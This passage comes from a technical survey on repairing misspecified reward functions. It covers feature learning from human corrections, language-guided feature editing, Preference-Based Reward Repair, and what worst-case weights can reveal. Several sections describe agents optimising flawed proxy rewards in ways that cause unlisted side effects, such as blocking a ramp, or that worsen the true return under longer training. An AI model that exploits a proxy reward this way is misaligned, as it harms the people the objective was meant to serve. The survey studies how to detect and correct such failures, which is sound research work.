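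Every extra feature makes the agent more cautious, whether or not the feature matters, and makes the covariance matrix harder to estimate. With normally distributed features and 150 independent steps from the reference policy, the estimated $D^2$ is on average about 3% too large for 3 features but about three times its true value for 100. Near-duplicate features also bring back the problem of small eigenvalues. The designer can reduce these drawbacks by collecting more data from the reference policy, and by restricting the size or sign of the new weights where there is good reason to.

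Extra features can do more damage if a learner also has to infer the weights. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studies rewards learned from people's comparisons, where some features correlate with the true reward in the data but have no effect on it. When the learned reward relied on these distractors, training on it led the agent much further from the situations in the data. A max-min agent with fixed limits on the weights avoids this particular mistake because it never infers from a chance correlation that a feature is valuable.

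New tests by Kusaka and colleagues suggest that a learner can recover from such errors if it keeps seeing new behaviour. In their heating task, the leader infers the follower's reward and adapts the building to it. With the right features, the leader's return was −129.6. Adding two irrelevant features lowered it only to −131.8, and adding five lowered it to −130.9. Leaving out interactions between the temperatures of different zones had no clear effect, with returns from −128.4 to −129.5. A leader that ignored the follower's response got −153.2. These figures measure how well the leader does its own job, so they do not show that the inferred reward would be safe to optimise.

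### Learning a missing feature from people

Sometimes nobody thinks of a feature until the agent does something wrong. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let people teach a robot arm the missing feature at that point.

The robot first has to detect that its features cannot explain a person's correction. It assumes that people choose a path $\tau$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta R_\theta(\tau))$, where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the path's reward. A high $\beta$ means the corrections make sense under the robot's reward, while a value near zero means they look random. The robot estimates $\beta$ together with the reward weights. If the estimate of $\beta$ is below a threshold, the robot asks for help before changing any of them.

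The person then provides several "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, they place the arm above the laptop and move it away until the distance seems comfortable, then repeat this in other directions. The feature should fall steadily along each trace, so every pair of points on it is a training example. A trace with 21 points gives 210 pairs. A small neural network learns a function $\phi$ from these pairs, on the assumption that the person ranks state $s$ above $s'$ with probability

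$$\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

The training also gives the starting points of different traces similar scores, and does the same for their end points. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, updates the weights using the original correction and plans a new path.

In tests on a physical arm and with users in a simulator, the learned rewards worked better in new situations than rewards learned from full demonstrations, and they needed less data from people. But the network had trouble learning from positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the data. Bobu and colleagues therefore report results from networks that received only positions or only orientations. This approach requires someone to know which of the two matters.

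*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to teaching before deployment. The person teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates how to combine them.

Adding features eventually produces an unwieldy list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets a person correct the robot in ordinary language, and a language model can then add a feature, broaden one or remove one. If the person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model might add a feature for distance from the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In a simple navigation task, scored from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best, a method that can only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. The full method, which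 can make all three kinds of edit, consistently scored higher overall than methods limited to one.

Other recent methods ask people better questions, but only about features the robot already has. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) identifies features for which the demonstrations give too little information and asks for more demonstrations of them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does the same with comparisons, starting from a given list of candidate features. Both reduce uncertainty about the features' weights but do not change the list of features.

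The weak point of learning features on demand is detecting that a feature is missing. In their earlier study of demonstrations and corrections, Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise if its other features explain the input fairly well. The robot then needs rich and varied data to notice the gap. Low confidence may also mean that the robot has the wrong model of how people behave, and their method cannot tell this apart from a missing feature. A false alarm does fairly little harm, because the person can say that there is nothing to teach. Failing to notice a missing feature is worse, and a longer feature list makes this more likely because it gives the robot more ways to explain a correction wrongly.

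### Repairing the proxy

People can often tell which of two outcomes is better without being able to say why. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such judgements to correct a proxy without naming the missing feature. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's proxy and adds a learned correction $g$:

1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current correction.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy.
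3. Ask which run is better in pairs that contain one run from each.
4. Update the correction with all the answers so far, and repeat.

The correction is a neural network, so it can respond to anything in the agent's observations. Its training has three parts. The first is the usual loss for matching people's preferences between two runs. The second keeps the correction near zero on both runs when the original proxy ranked them correctly. The third keeps the correction near zero on the preferred run when the proxy ranked them wrongly.

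Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to a run that blocks the ramp and 8 to ordinary driving, but people prefer ordinary driving. The learner could fix the ranking by adding 3 points to ordinary driving or by subtracting 3 from blocking the ramp. The third part favours subtracting points. Without these extra terms, the repaired reward also raised the scores of the reference policy's mistakes.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) also learns a correction to an existing reward from comparisons. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this approach, they used only comparisons between pairs of runs from the current policy. If both runs block the ramp, comparing them gives little information about whether blocking it is acceptable.

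Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks. It ended up better than the reference policy in all four, and matched or beat every alternative they tried. After two corrections, it was well ahead of the alternatives in every task except traffic, where it did as well as learning a reward from scratch. The alternatives included the divergence penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues, but not Max-Min or Linear Max-Min.

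One version of the method has a total regret that grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds if the return of each run is a weighted sum of known features. That version sometimes compares other pairs of policies, chosen because their features differ most in directions where the weights are uncertain. The version used in the experiments leaves out this step, so the bound does not apply to it. A second theorem, which does not assume linear returns, shows that once the trained policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy. This theorem assumes that people answer without error and judge each run by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones.

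The experimenters generated all the preferences from the true reward, with some random noise. Real people would have to judge runs of 192 steps in the pandemic task and 5,760 in the glucose task, and might overlook the side effect that the proxy omits. Each pair includes a run of the reference policy, which matters because a side effect is easier to notice next to a run that lacks it. The repaired reward can also fail under much longer training, which eventually made the true return worse in the glucose task.

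Repairing the proxy can be combined with max-min training. Liu and colleagues suggest building a better proxy with other methods and then training against rewards correlated with it. In the linear version, the designer could add the correction as an extra feature, so that the repaired proxy is again a weighted sum and the adversary can vary the correction's weight.

### What the worst-case weights can and cannot show

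The worst-case weights can help a designer decide which of the listed criteria to examine first, and computing them after training costs almost nothing. But they cannot reveal a feature that is absent. The adversary calculates them only from averages, covariances and correlations of the listed features, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same worst-case weights, however differently they behave. The pandemic results of Liu and colleagues illustrate this for the policy trained with Linear Max-Min:

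| Worst-case weight | Infections | Level of restrictions | Abrupt changes | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy's features | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.02 | not listed |
| True reward's features | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

Adding political cost to the list hardly changed the weights on the three original features. Nothing in the first row suggests that the most important weakness is missing.

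A better place to look for missing features is the part of the policy's behaviour that the listed features cannot match. Policy A drives fast in the left lane twice as often as the reference policy. Using speed and lane, the closest ratio the designer can fit is 1.52, which leaves an unexplained excess of 0.48. In a larger task, the designer could sort situations by this excess and watch recordings of those at the top, which in traffic might show cars parked on the ramp. Calculating the excess requires a good estimate of the density ratio, and the designer cannot tell from the excess whether the behaviour is harmful. If it is, the recordings show which feature to add.
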